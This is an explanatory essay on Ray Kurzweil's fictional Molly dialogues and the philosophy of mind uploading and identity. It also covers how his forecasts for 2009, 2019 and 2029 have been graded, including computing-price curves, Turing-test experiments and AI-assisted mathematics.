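# Ray Kurzweil's Molly dialogues: a fictional human who merges with machines by 2099

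## Is the Molly of 2099 the same person, and what do the 2005 dialogues add?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who forecasts the future of computing. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he ends his chapters with conversations between himself and Molly, a fictional reader, whom he meets again in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Over the century she takes on neural implants, devices in the nervous system that restore or extend an ability, and falls in love with George, her virtual assistant, a software personality that works for her and talks with her. By 2099 she has no brain of her own. She runs as software on the Web and has merged with George. In chapter 12, Kurzweil asks whether she ever wonders if she is the same person. She answers that of course she is. She remembers her life before her mind was first scanned, during the decade when the new medium took over portions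 of it, and since. Kurzweil replies that she has merely inherited Molly's memories. He argues that a scan produces a copy, and that the original Molly might have lived on and "evolved off in some other direction". Molly says her contemporaries settled this at least twenty years ago.

Molly's memories are weak evidence that she is the same person. Kurzweil says in chapter 6 that a person rebuilt from a scan will remember growing up in Brooklyn and walking into the scanner, but a copy made while the original stood watching would remember it too. Her contemporaries' agreement is even weaker evidence, because nearly all of them have gone through the same process, and anyone who did not survive it cannot object. Her remark that the change did not happen all at once is a stronger argument.

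### Replacing a brain and copying it

Kurzweil works the argument out in chapter 3 with a man called Jack. Jack gets a cochlear implant, then switches on circuits that bypass his aging speech-detection regions. He adds implants for vision and memory, and his friends still see the same silly grin. In the end he replaces his whole brain with electronics. Laid out in steps, the case that he survives is this:

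1. Replacing a small part of a brain with a device that does the same work leaves the person who he was. People with cochlear implants are the evidence.
2. If Jack is the same man after one operation, and the same again after the next, he is the same man after both.
3. A long enough series of such operations leaves no neurons.
4. So the man without neurons is Jack.

The case against starts from a scan that does no harm:

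1. After the scan Jack sits where he sat before. He may not even know whether anybody has built a copy.
2. The copy is therefore somebody else, since there are now two men with separate futures.
3. Killing the original afterwards cannot turn the copy into him.
4. A scan that destroys the brain while reading it does the same copying and killing in a single step.
5. So a transfer of this kind kills Jack, and a new man goes on with his memories.

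Kurzweil writes that one can argue that any transfer amounts to suicide, and that the crew in *Star Trek* commit it each time they teleport. The standard answer, he says, is that the atoms in a body change constantly, so a person must be a pattern, like the shape that water keeps as it runs past rocks in a stream, and the new Jack has that pattern. Kurzweil grants this answer some merit, but the old Jack, waiting for somebody to extinguish him, may suddenly see what is wrong with it.

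The gradual argument assumes that a person stays the same through any number of small steps, but those steps can add up to a large difference. The other argument assumes that there must be a fact about which man is Jack. The British philosopher Derek Parfit denied that such a fact is what matters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he discusses a teleporter that leaves the original alive, and argues that people should care about the continuation of their psychology, which a copy provides. On his view, the question Molly and Kurzweil are debating matters less than they think, but neither of them adopts this position.

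Molly's appeal to her gradual history also has a problem. Somebody could have kept the scans of each portion of her brain and assembled a second Molly with the same memories. The first Molly has a better claim to being the original person only if staying the same person requires a mind that runs without interruption. Yet she now lives as a file with backups, in a world where people expect to survive interruptions.

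### Mind files and the movement to destroy all copies

Kurzweil calls the stored data that make up such a person a "mind file". Molly reports that regulations in 2099 require at least three backup copies, none more than ten minutes old, and that the authorities must hold at least one. Some people demand the right to terminate their own mind file and destroy every copy. The Yorks, a movement that began by opposing technology and whose members have since become software themselves, now campaign mainly for this right. Molly, who catalogs the proposals, sympathizes with the right to control one's own destiny, but she regards the copies as knowledge and believes that destroying knowledge is a sin.

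Here Kurzweil returns to the identity question. If the authorities said they had destroyed every copy but secretly kept one and ran it later, you would never know. He asks whether this contradicts the premise that people on "the other side" have the same continuity of consciousness as the originals. Molly says it doesn't. When he asks her to explain, she says he wouldn't understand, although she told him earlier that almost nothing is beyond an unenhanced human. Then she admits that she is confused.

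He does not fully spell out the reasoning, but it leaves Molly with two uncomfortable positions. If the person who wakes from the secret copy is Molly, then destroying the known copies did not end her, and whether she is gone for good depends on a file she has never heard of. If that person is not Molly, then backups never protected anyone. A Molly restored after an accident would be a new person with her memories, and the Molly of 2099, who came from scans, would seem to be a new person too.

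She could accept that the secret copy is her, but she would then have to say that she had only been suspended, like a patient under deep anesthesia, and that she was wrong to think destroying the known copies would end her. This is odd but not contradictory, so her first answer was defensible, even though she never defends it. It would be harder if the authorities ran two of her backups at once. Old Jack's complaint would then apply again, because two people who go separate ways cannot both be her.

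Kurzweil is also inconsistent when he writes in his own voice. In chapter 6 he calls it an open question whether the rebuilt person has the same consciousness. A few pages later he writes that immortality will be a matter of making frequent backups, and that a careless person will have to load an old copy and repeat the recent past. This second claim makes sense only if the restored person is the same person as the original.

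The law is as unsettled as the philosophy. Courts in Molly's 2099 can compel disclosure of the parts of a mind file that correspond to what used to be documents. They are not supposed to reach the parts that correspond to thinking, and lawyers litigate endlessly over the difference. It is not fully settled whether the same limits cover backups, and Molly has joined a movement to keep backups out of court. People also suspect government investigators of reading the backups, which the agencies deny. All of this comes from Molly. Kurzweil himself forecasts only that people will move their entire mind files to new hardware well before the century ends.

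Molly's merger with George makes it harder to say whether she is still the same person, a difficulty Kurzweil never pursues. She describes their mind as one society, in which George was "the big spider". They share their stores of knowledge at all times and can separate only their outer layers, their personalities. She has kept her old personality for its sentimental value, and she has others, some of them invented by George. The pattern view is plausible for ordinary people because their patterns change slowly, but its implications are much less clear for somebody whose original pattern is a small part of a far larger one. In 2029, Molly worked for a census commission that already struggled to count software persons, who can combine and split. By 2099, it has given up counting people and counts computation instead. If nobody can say where one person ends and another begins, there may be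 no definite answer to whether this is still Molly.

### The speakers of 2005

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) brought back two versions of Molly alongside other speakers. The dialogues are now about the Singularity, his name for a period of very rapid change, around 2045, in which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and merges with it. Those most relevant to the merger are at the ends of chapters 1 and 6 and throughout chapter 7.

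| Speaker | Chapters of these dialogues | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | 1, 7 | Defends the merger; cannot settle what he himself is |
| Molly 2004 | 1, 6, 7 | A skeptical human who would like to stay as she is |
| Molly 2104 | 1, 6, 7 | Nonbiological; changes and merges her identity at will |
| George 2048 | 1, 6 | A machine intelligence who offers devotion and reassurance |
| Ned Ludd, legendary namesake of the Luddites | 1, 6 | Opposes the merger |
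| Charles Darwin | 1, 6, 7 | Treats self-improving machines as a new line of evolution |
| Timothy Leary, the 1960s advocate of psychedelic drugs | 1, 6 | Supplies mystical one-liners |
| Sigmund Freud | 7 | Hears Ray's philosophy as a symptom |
| Bill Gates | 7 | Agrees "99 percent"; expects machine consciousness to differ from ours |

*The Large and Small Powers of Ten*, Jolly's review of the 2005 book, also lists an environmentalist named Bill, evidently not Gates, and two bacteria, one of them a futurist.

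George 2048 has the name and job of the George in the 1999 book, but Kurzweil gives no sign that they are the same character. In the earlier book, George was already close to Molly by 2029, helped her son with his homework and eventually merged with her. In the 2005 book, he introduces himself to a Molly who does not know him and offers to be her virtual assistant, and nobody mentions a shared past. Molly 2104 does not speak as someone who has merged with him either. She tells him that he is "only Epoch Five", the stage before intelligence spreads through the universe. The dates would allow a single story in which the two merge after 2048, but it is safer to read him as a new character in the same role.

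The exchange with Gates comes closest to a disagreement about identity. Gates accepts that machines will be conscious but thinks their consciousness will be of a different type, because a million computers can become one computer while each human has an individuality that nobody can bridge. Ray calls this human separateness a limitation of biology and says machines will be able to merge and remain individuals at the same time. He does not explain how one would tell which individual was which, a problem Molly's census commission could not solve.

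### What Kurzweil concludes about himself

Chapter 7 takes up consciousness first. Ray says that even if all humans who seem conscious are conscious, it remains a mystery why his consciousness is attached to this particular person, who read Tom Swift Jr. books as a child and became an inventor, and not to the singer Alanis Morissette. None of the other characters resolves this for him. Freud asks whether he would like to be her, Molly 2004 tells him that he is simply who he is, and Darwin calls the question a tautology. Ray partly agrees that it sounds meaningless, but complains that talk of consciousness always turns into talk of psychology or behavior. Darwin then suggests that Ray has made himself who he is. Molly 2104 says she does this directly, sometimes by combining her thought patterns with somebody else's, and her younger self replies that people in 2004 call that falling in love.

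The prose that follows is the most careful treatment of identity in either book. Kurzweil again begins with the turnover of matter in the body. The actin filaments in a neuron's branches last about forty seconds, the proteins that power its synapses last about an hour, and a neuron replaces all its molecules within a month. He concludes that he is a pattern. But he then imagines that technicians copy him in his sleep and announce in the morning that they no longer need his old body. He "may beg to differ", because the copy, whom he names Ray 2, is not him, and destroying the original would be the end of him. He applies the same reasoning to cryonics, the freezing of the newly dead in the hope of later revival. If the revivers have to rebuild the person from new materials, the result will be a copy like Ray 2.

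Kurzweil then turns to gradual replacement, Molly's best defense, which seems to work at first. Surgeons or nanobots (hypothetical microscopic robots) replace one portion of his brain after another, and nobody ever misses him. But the process ends with the equivalent of Ray 2 and no Ray 1, so he concludes that gradual replacement also means the end of him. Since ordinary biology replaces him too, he suggests that somebody else may be taking his place all the time.

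This is a large concession. In 1999 Molly could base her case on the decade her transfer took, but in 2005 Kurzweil argues that the decade makes no difference. His argument has a gap. It treats two end products as the same person because they are alike, but someone who thinks that history matters could say that the Ray who changed slowly is Ray and that the one built overnight is not. Kurzweil does not consider this reply, nor does he claim to have answered the objections to his view. He says that "despite these dilemmas" his philosophy remains "patternism", the view that he is principally a pattern that persists in time. Later in the chapter he explains that he wanted to show how each assumption about the copy leads to its opposite.

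The next dialogue is about how far a self extends. Molly 2004 says that she is basically her brain and body, and Ray asks whether that includes the food in her gut. She excludes it, along with the bacteria. Then she notices that some of her thoughts seem to come from elsewhere, and Ray adds that loved ones can feel like part of oneself. By the end she has changed her mind and finds the idea of having no boundary "kind of appealing", but this doesn't resolve the earlier question about the sleeping man and his copy.

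### Ned Ludd's case against the merger

Ned has a small part, mostly one-sentence remarks. When Darwin observes in chapter 1 that machines able to design their successors close the loop, Ned adds that humans would be out of the loop. He calls the process a precarious runaway, and Darwin replies that this is basically what evolution is. Ned then cites the prediction by Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that people will become contented pets and will not be free. Ray expects the new intelligence to respect its biological heritage, and George calls that respect reverence.

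Molly 2004 raises most of the objections from there. She suspects that a biological body will look like a waste of matter and energy, and that she will be pressured to give hers up. Ray answers that keeping her would take a negligible share of the matter and energy available, and compares it to preserving the rain forest. She replies that rain forest preservation is going badly. When she asks for real animals and plants, Ray says the whole biosphere is worth keeping, and George confirms that this "has been the consensus for at least several years now".

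George means to be comforting, but the stronger party can revise a consensus that is only a few years old, and nobody offers Molly a way to hold him to it. Reverence doesn't answer the charge about pets either, because Kaczynski's complaint was about freedom and George promises good treatment. Ned does win an argument in chapter 6, where he suggests that human art will be to the Singularity's art what the art of bacteria is to ours. Molly recalls wiping away some artistic mold patterns, Ned takes this as proof of his point, and the conversation moves on.

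Still, Ned is a weaker critic than Molly 2004, and he does not get his strongest case. Kurzweil keeps that for the prose of chapter 8, which covers the computer scientist Bill Joy's wish to limit technologies that are too dangerous and Kurzweil's own estimate that a runaway nanobot would need only about 130 doublings to match the planet's biomass. Kurzweil replies there that giving up whole fields of research would take a totalitarian government and would drive the work underground. Ned could have used Joy's argument, the nanobot estimate, or Jolly's remark that those who understand these technologies will control them while most other people merely consume them. Instead he borrows from a murderer, which loses him sympathy before he has argued anything.

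One chapter of Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) is a dialogue between him and a doubter named Cassandra, after the Trojan prophetess whom nobody believed. She questions him about his timetable, in which AI surpasses people at every skill by 2029 and people connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s.

### Searle and McGinn: is anybody there at all?

Two philosophers raised a question that comes before which Molly this is, namely whether she would have a mind at all. John Searle of Berkeley debated Kurzweil on machine consciousness at a technology conference in 1998 and reviewed the 1999 book in the *New York Review of Books*, relying on his Chinese room argument. In it, a man in a room who knows no Chinese follows rules for matching Chinese symbols to other symbols. His answers could satisfy a Chinese speaker although he understands nothing, and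 Searle argued that a computer does no more than this man. In his view, faster computers only match symbols faster, and simulating a brain is not the same as producing what a brain produces. Colin McGinn, in the *New York Times*, argued that a machine could reproduce human behavior without any inner experience. If it did, uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run its mind as software, would lose the mind instead of moving it.

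If they are right, gradual replacement is no safer than copying. Molly's awareness could have faded during the decade of her transfer while her behavior stayed the same, and she would still say in 2099 that she knows who she is.

In chapter 9 of the 2005 book, Kurzweil answers the Chinese room argument by saying that the man is only one component and that the whole system understands, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons do. On inner experience, he agrees that no objective test can detect consciousness. He predicts that people will still accept machines' claims to be conscious, because the machines will be persuasive and will get mad at anyone who doubts them. He calls this "a political and psychological prediction, not a philosophical argument", and it does not answer McGinn's objection.

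### The dialogues as writing

Jolly likes the 2005 dialogues. He calls them "playful exchanges" and thinks the characters give a fuller picture of a future that Kurzweil otherwise defines vaguely. He admits that the resulting list of marvels reads like a catalog of science fiction tropes without the research behind it. He disagrees with an Amazon reviewer who found the book "divorced from the humanities", though he grants that Kurzweil focuses mainly on the technology's potential.

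Kurzweil's portrayal of Molly in 1999 is easier to fault. He gives her a diary about muffins, dress sizes and a trainer at the gym, and uses it to show how much of a person's thinking concerns the body. A century later she appears as a twenty-year-old woman because she knew he would want her that way. He jokes that readers will accuse him of preferring younger women, but he doesn't answer the complaint. When they part, she tells him she is ready to be anything he wants or needs.

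Kurzweil's portrayal of Molly matters for his argument as well as for taste, because she is the only character in the 1999 book who describes what it is like to have merged with machines. He makes her grateful, flirtatious and eager to please him. When she says that she is still Molly, Kurzweil replies that he has "no problem" with that, and they move on to her work.

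## How did the forecasts for 2009 and 2019 turn out?

The dates in Molly's story depend on the price of computing. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil expects $1,000, in 1999 dollars, to buy about 10¹² calculations per second (cps) in 2009. He expects it to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ cps by 2019, his estimate for one human brain, and 2 × 10¹⁹ cps, or a thousand brains, by 2029.

In Kurzweil's forecasts, the computing power that $1,000 buys grows 20,000-fold from 2009 to 2019, which is 14.3 doublings, or one every 8.4 months. From 2019 to 2029 it grows 1,000-fold, which is about ten doublings, or one every 12 months. Kurzweil also gives 12 months as the doubling time in 1999, so the forecast growth speeds up for a decade and then returns to its 1999 pace. This is odd given what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, his claim that technological progress speeds up exponentially because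 each advance helps to make the next. Under such a law the doubling time should keep shrinking. At a steady 12 months, $1,000 would have bought only about 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 2019.

The kink may come from the price, because Kurzweil gives two prices for a brain's worth of computing in 2019. The timeline at the back of the book says $1,000, but chapter 10 says $4,000. At $4,000, both decades have a doubling time of about ten months. He also changes what he counts. The 2009 figure is for an ordinary personal computer, while the brain figure counts "connection calculations", with 100 trillion connections between neurons each making 200 calculations a second. In chapter 6 he starts with $2,000 worth of neural-network chips, which performed 2 billion such calculations a second in 1997, and doubles that rate 23 times to reach about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ in 2020.

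Graphics cards give consumers the most computing power for their money. The table compares three of them with the curve, counting 32-bit operations at each card's peak rate. The forecast for 2026 is interpolated between those for 2019 and 2029.

| Year | $1,000 of 1999 in that year's money | Forecast (cps) | Graphics card and price | Peak operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | about $1,290 | 10¹² | Nvidia GTX 280, about $500 | 0.9 × 10¹² |
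| 2019 | about $1,530 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, from $999 | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| 2026 | about $2,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | Nvidia RTX 5090, $1,999 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |

The 2009 forecast was right if measured by a peak rate that few programs reach. The 2019 forecast was too high by a factor of about 1,500, or several hundred at the $4,000 price. Counting 16-bit operations may be fairer, because a simulated connection doesn't need 32-bit precision. The 2019 card could do about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ of those a second, so the forecast was still too high by a factor of nearly 200.

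By 2026 the gap in 32-bit arithmetic is about 24,000-fold. The RTX 5090 dates from January 2025, but even a card twice as good would leave a gap of about 12,000-fold. Nvidia's highest figure for the card, about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, counts 4-bit operations and includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Even that is below what Kurzweil expected for 2019. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI found in 2022 that 32-bit performance per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. At that pace, $1,000 would not buy the computing power Kurzweil predicted for 2019 until the 2040s.

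### The scores

Kurzweil has graded his own forecasts for 2009 twice. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven that seemed to have failed, and Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108. By his count, 89 were entirely correct, 13 were "essentially correct", 3 were partially correct, 2 were about ten years off, and one, which he called tongue in cheek, was wrong. The science journalist John Rennie reports these figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) and adds the entirely and essentially correct forecasts together to get 102 of 108, or 94.4 percent.

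That October, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed each forecast in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Of what were now 147 forecasts, he rated 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He combines the first two groups to get 86 percent. "Essentially correct" means that he expected the forecast to come true within a few years. He thinks counting these is fair because he made his forecasts by decade, and because his critics had said they would come true decades or centuries late, or never, rather than a few years late.

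Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, recruited outside graders on the forum Less Wrong and on Reddit. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine submitted marks. According to Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the 2009 forecasts into 172 statements, gave each volunteer a separate random order, and asked them to mark each statement from 1 (true) to 5 (false). He allowed Kurzweil two extra years, to 2011. He asked volunteers not to give ambiguous wording the benefit of the doubt and not to penalize trivial forecasts. A forecast counted only if somebody who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it.

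In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 forecasts with 105 statements and 34 assessors, 24 of whom marked every statement. He told the assessors to ignore the effects of COVID-19, which had just made remote teaching normal.

| | Forecasts for 2009 | Forecasts for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments made | 531 | 3,078 |
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
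| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | just over 50% |

The 2009 counts come from *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, judged the 2009 forecasts more harshly. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports their result as 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. Those volunteers chose which statements to mark and could see each other's answers, so their result deserves less weight.

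The 2019 assessors agreed moderately well. The standard deviation of their marks on a five-point scale averaged 0.97 per statement, where 0 means everyone gave the same mark and 2 means half said "true" and half said "false". They disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, over whether a student without a computer was "rarely an issue". They unanimously marked five statements false, all about virtual reality or lifelike presence at a distance.

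These scores are all hard to judge because nobody asked other people in 1999 to forecast the same things. Armstrong and his coauthors call 42 percent impressive for 2009 because many of the statements were specific, but they describe this as a subjective impression. They also advise readers to trust Kurzweil's model of exponential trends over his personal judgment. That advice looked reasonable in 2014, but the computing-price curve, the model's most exact forecast, has since missed by more than most of his guesses about what people would do with computers.

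### Why the scores differ

The grades differ partly because the graders divided the text into forecasts differently. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. He counts this as one forecast and marks it wrong. Armstrong counts two, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true. Splitting helps Kurzweil in this case, but it hurts him where several statements depend on one technology, because they all fail together.

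A larger part of the disagreement over the forecasts' accuracy comes from words such as "commonly" and "routinely". Kurzweil forecast that people would commonly use three-dimensional chips in 2009. He marks this correct, though he cites a projection that one important kind would have 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015. Rennie calls the chips a niche product. Kurzweil also marks correct his forecast that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", citing iPods pinned to blouses and a travel jacket with 18 pockets. He forecast a dozen computers on and around each person, and to reach that number he counts the printer on the desk and suggests that the cores inside a processor will soon supply the rest.

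Kurzweil also grades his forecasts inconsistently. His report rates translation by telephone twice. Under "Communication" he rates it essentially correct, since one could argue about how common it is. Under "Disabilities", where the forecast is that hearing people commonly use translating devices too, he rates it correct. He cites the same evidence both times, an iPhone app called Jibbigo that came out in October 2009.

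Readers in 1999 expected more. *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, said that the translating telephone would be "perfected" within ten years and that a Japanese friend would hear Japanese in the caller's own voice. Armstrong's rule about profit is a better test of a forecast than Kurzweil's method, because it depends on what such a reader would have understood, not on whether any reading of the sentence fits the facts. As Rennie points out, a business that planned around translating telephones being in common use in 2009 would have lost money.

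The marks also depend on who gives them. Kurzweil knows what he meant, and he knows of many products, some made by his own companies. He uses his reading machine for the blind as evidence for several of the forecasts he marks correct. The volunteers may not have heard of the products he cites. He accuses his critics of picking out the failures, misreading the wording and not knowing what was already on sale. The first charge is fair against Anissimov's list of seven but not against Armstrong, whose volunteers worked through the statements in random order. The other two could explain a few marks, but they can't easily explain a fall from 86 percent to 42, especially when Kurzweil's own examples often show a product that existed but that few people used.

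None of these exercises treats Molly's lines the same way as the chapter text. Rennie objects to this in the case of cancer. In the chapter on 2009, Kurzweil suggests only that drugs which cut off a tumor's blood supply will help to reduce cancer. Molly then tells him that he was too cautious and that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. He answers that this was "just not a prediction I was willing to make". Rennie calls that having it both ways, and he has a point, since Kurzweil gets the excitement of the bold forecast without having to grade it. That forecast would have been wrong, as cancer is still the second most common cause of death in the United States.

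Armstrong and colleagues treat Molly's story separately. They write that a story is not evidence about the future, but that its characters' reactions imply that real people would react the same way. They draw two forecasts from it: people will perceive feelings in AIs, and social ties between people and AIs will hold a mixed society together. They consider the first quite solid, because people have long seen minds in clouds and simple chatbots. They find the second much more doubtful, because an AI may be too alien for human social pressure to work on it.

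### Two hits and two misses

Kurzweil was clearly right that people in 2009 would mainly use portable computers. Laptop sales overtook desktop sales worldwide in the third quarter of 2008, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million, and Rennie agrees that nobody could object if Kurzweil's sentence had ended before it mentioned jewelry. Kurzweil also forecast that people in 2019 would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost every move they made. This was much less obvious in 1999, and the assessors gave it one of their best marks, an average of 1.4.

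Kurzweil's forecast of continuous prosperity was wrong. He wrote that, "despite occasional corrections", the decade to 2009 would see continuous economic expansion. The decade ended in the worst American recession since the 1930s. Kurzweil still marks the forecast correct, because it allowed for corrections and because real output grew by about a fifth over the ten years, with "a small decline in 2009". But his own table shows that real output per person peaked in 2007 and fell in both 2008 and 2009, for a total drop of nearly 4 percent. A forecast of continuous growth that allows for a slump of this size doesn't rule out much.

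The forecasts about virtual touch failed more completely. Kurzweil expected a fully convincing tactile environment to be widely available by 2019. People would use it for medical examinations and for sex, and would often prefer virtual sex even when their partner was nearby. Every assessor who marked these statements called them false. In 2010 Kurzweil still thought the technology was coming, and he had filed patent applications for a system in which each lover embraces a mannequin or robot that stands in for the other. In 2026 consumer headsets reproduce sight and sound well, but touch is mostly limited to vibration in a hand controller.

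### Forecasts that came late

Some readers of the 2019 results suggested that Kurzweil is right but about ten years early. Others thought that everything takes twice as long as he expects, which would make his 2019 forecasts come true around 2039. The forecasts that came true late don't fit either rule very closely.

Translation by phone took about fifteen years longer than Kurzweil forecast. Microsoft showed spoken translation in Skype calls in 2014, and Samsung built call translation into its Galaxy phones in January 2024. In August 2025 Google introduced phones that translate calls in an imitation of the speaker's voice, in languages including Japanese, which is very nearly what the Monitor's reviewer described. As of 2026, call translation is an ordinary feature of expensive phones, though it is unclear how many people use it.

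Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 assistants would understand speech, solve problems and have animated personalities, and that they would be a primary way of using information services. The two favorites would be Maggie, a waitress, and Michelle, a stripper. He marked the forecast partially correct because of Siri, which came out as an iPhone app in February 2010. For the next decade Siri and its rivals mostly handled short commands. Open-ended spoken conversation reached the public in 2023, when OpenAI added voice conversation to ChatGPT. In 2026 more than a billion people use AI, and the leading systems can take on jobs that would occupy a skilled person for a day. Much of what George does for Molly as an assistant is now ordinary, though most people talk or type to a program without a face.

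These assistants arrived even though the $1,000 computer fell far behind Kurzweil's curve. They run in data centers, on hardware that no household could afford, and companies made up for much of the shortfall in cheap computing by spending more. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed the same pattern in 2020, writing that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software.

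Automated driving arrived in a different form from the one Kurzweil predicted. For 2009, he expected cars to lock onto control sensors in the highway while the driver sat back, and by 2019 he expected such systems in nearly all roads. In his 2010 report he marked the first forecast "Wrong (about ten years off)". Ten years was a good estimate for driverless cars, since Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. But the sensors are in the cars rather than the roads, and driverless service came to city streets before freeways, where Kurzweil thought automation would begin. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11, after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

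Kurzweil expected people to begin having relationships with automated personalities as "teachers, companions, and lovers" by 2019, and he was only a few years early. A few such apps existed by then, but the large audience came after Character.AI opened its service in 2022. A survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that nearly three quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion by 2025. This also confirms the easier of the two forecasts that Armstrong and his coauthors took from Molly's story.

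Molly's George has no owner that could go out of business. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, Futurism reported. According to TechSpot, 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. It said that the companions would keep running and that the buyer would also receive adult users' data.

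## How close is the world to the forecasts for 2029 and later?

Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 still have three years to come true. In chapter 11 of his 1999 book, he lists his own forecasts for that year, then talks to Molly, who is by then about fifty and works on the census. The table covers the forecasts from his list that are easiest to check.

| Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 | Position in December 2026 |
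|---|---|
| Machines pass forms of the Turing test, though controversy persists | Reached early |
| Machines create significant knowledge with little or no human help | Reached early in mathematics |
| Almost nobody works in production, agriculture or transport | Far behind |
| Neural implants are widely available | Far behind |
| Nanobots work in industry and, to a limited extent, in the bloodstream | Far behind |
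| Life expectancy is around 120 | Far behind |
| People increasingly discuss legal rights for machines | On course, but the law has moved the other way |
| People largely accept machines' claims to be conscious | Behind |

### Passing as human

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the first machines to pass the standard three-party Turing test. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. Guessing would be right half the time. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, and analyzed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. They told some models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, and told others to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party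 Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds 396 games of fifteen minutes each.

| Machine | Persona? | Length of game | Interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
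| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

Molly did better as a judge in 2019. She tells Kurzweil about a conversation with Sheila, who turned out to be a computer. Molly needed about twenty minutes to notice, and what gave Sheila away was that she was not sympathetic enough when Molly talked about being angry at her daughter. Real interrogators also looked for personality. Only 12 percent tested knowledge or reasoning, and the interrogators who typed nonsense or told the machine to ignore its instructions did best. Some people thought ELIZA was human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is.

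A later experiment, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), set no time limit, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail in Finnish, a language with less training data and a wide gap between formal and everyday speech. Of the 36 judges, 17 gave the right final verdict, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who went by colloquial Finnish were wrong more often than right. With so few judges, people's true success rate could still be about two in three. Speech may be harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73 percent of the time.

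All this is enough to meet Kurzweil's forecast, which requires only that machines appear to pass some valid forms of the test. It does not settle his bet with Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, who wagered in 2002 that no machine would pass by 2029. The $20,000 at stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

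The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out, are much stricter than those of the experiments. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer must then do two things:

1. It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
2. When the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

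None of these experiments followed those rules, so they don't settle the bet. Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029 if he pays for it. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test in 2014, he rejected the result and, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), expected a long period of dubious claims.

Kapor mainly argued that a machine without a body would give itself away when it talked about physical and emotional experience. The evidence is mixed. Segersven and a colleague had earlier found that a model knew rock climbers' slang but could not talk convincingly about fear. But Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective at telling people from machines, probably because people have written so much about those experiences. Two hours with a skilled judge is still a harder test than fifteen minutes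 with a stranger, but Kurzweil now looks more likely to win than Kapor.

### Machine-made discoveries

Kurzweil forecasts that machines will create "significant new knowledge" with little or no human intervention. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had probably been the most famous open problem in mathematics. On December 2, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems.

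The results are significant enough for Kurzweil's forecast. It is less clear how little human help they needed, because people still choose many of the problems and guide the work, as Pagano did. In September, 25 Fields Medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected that solutions are only a proxy for understanding, which they regard as the goal of mathematics.

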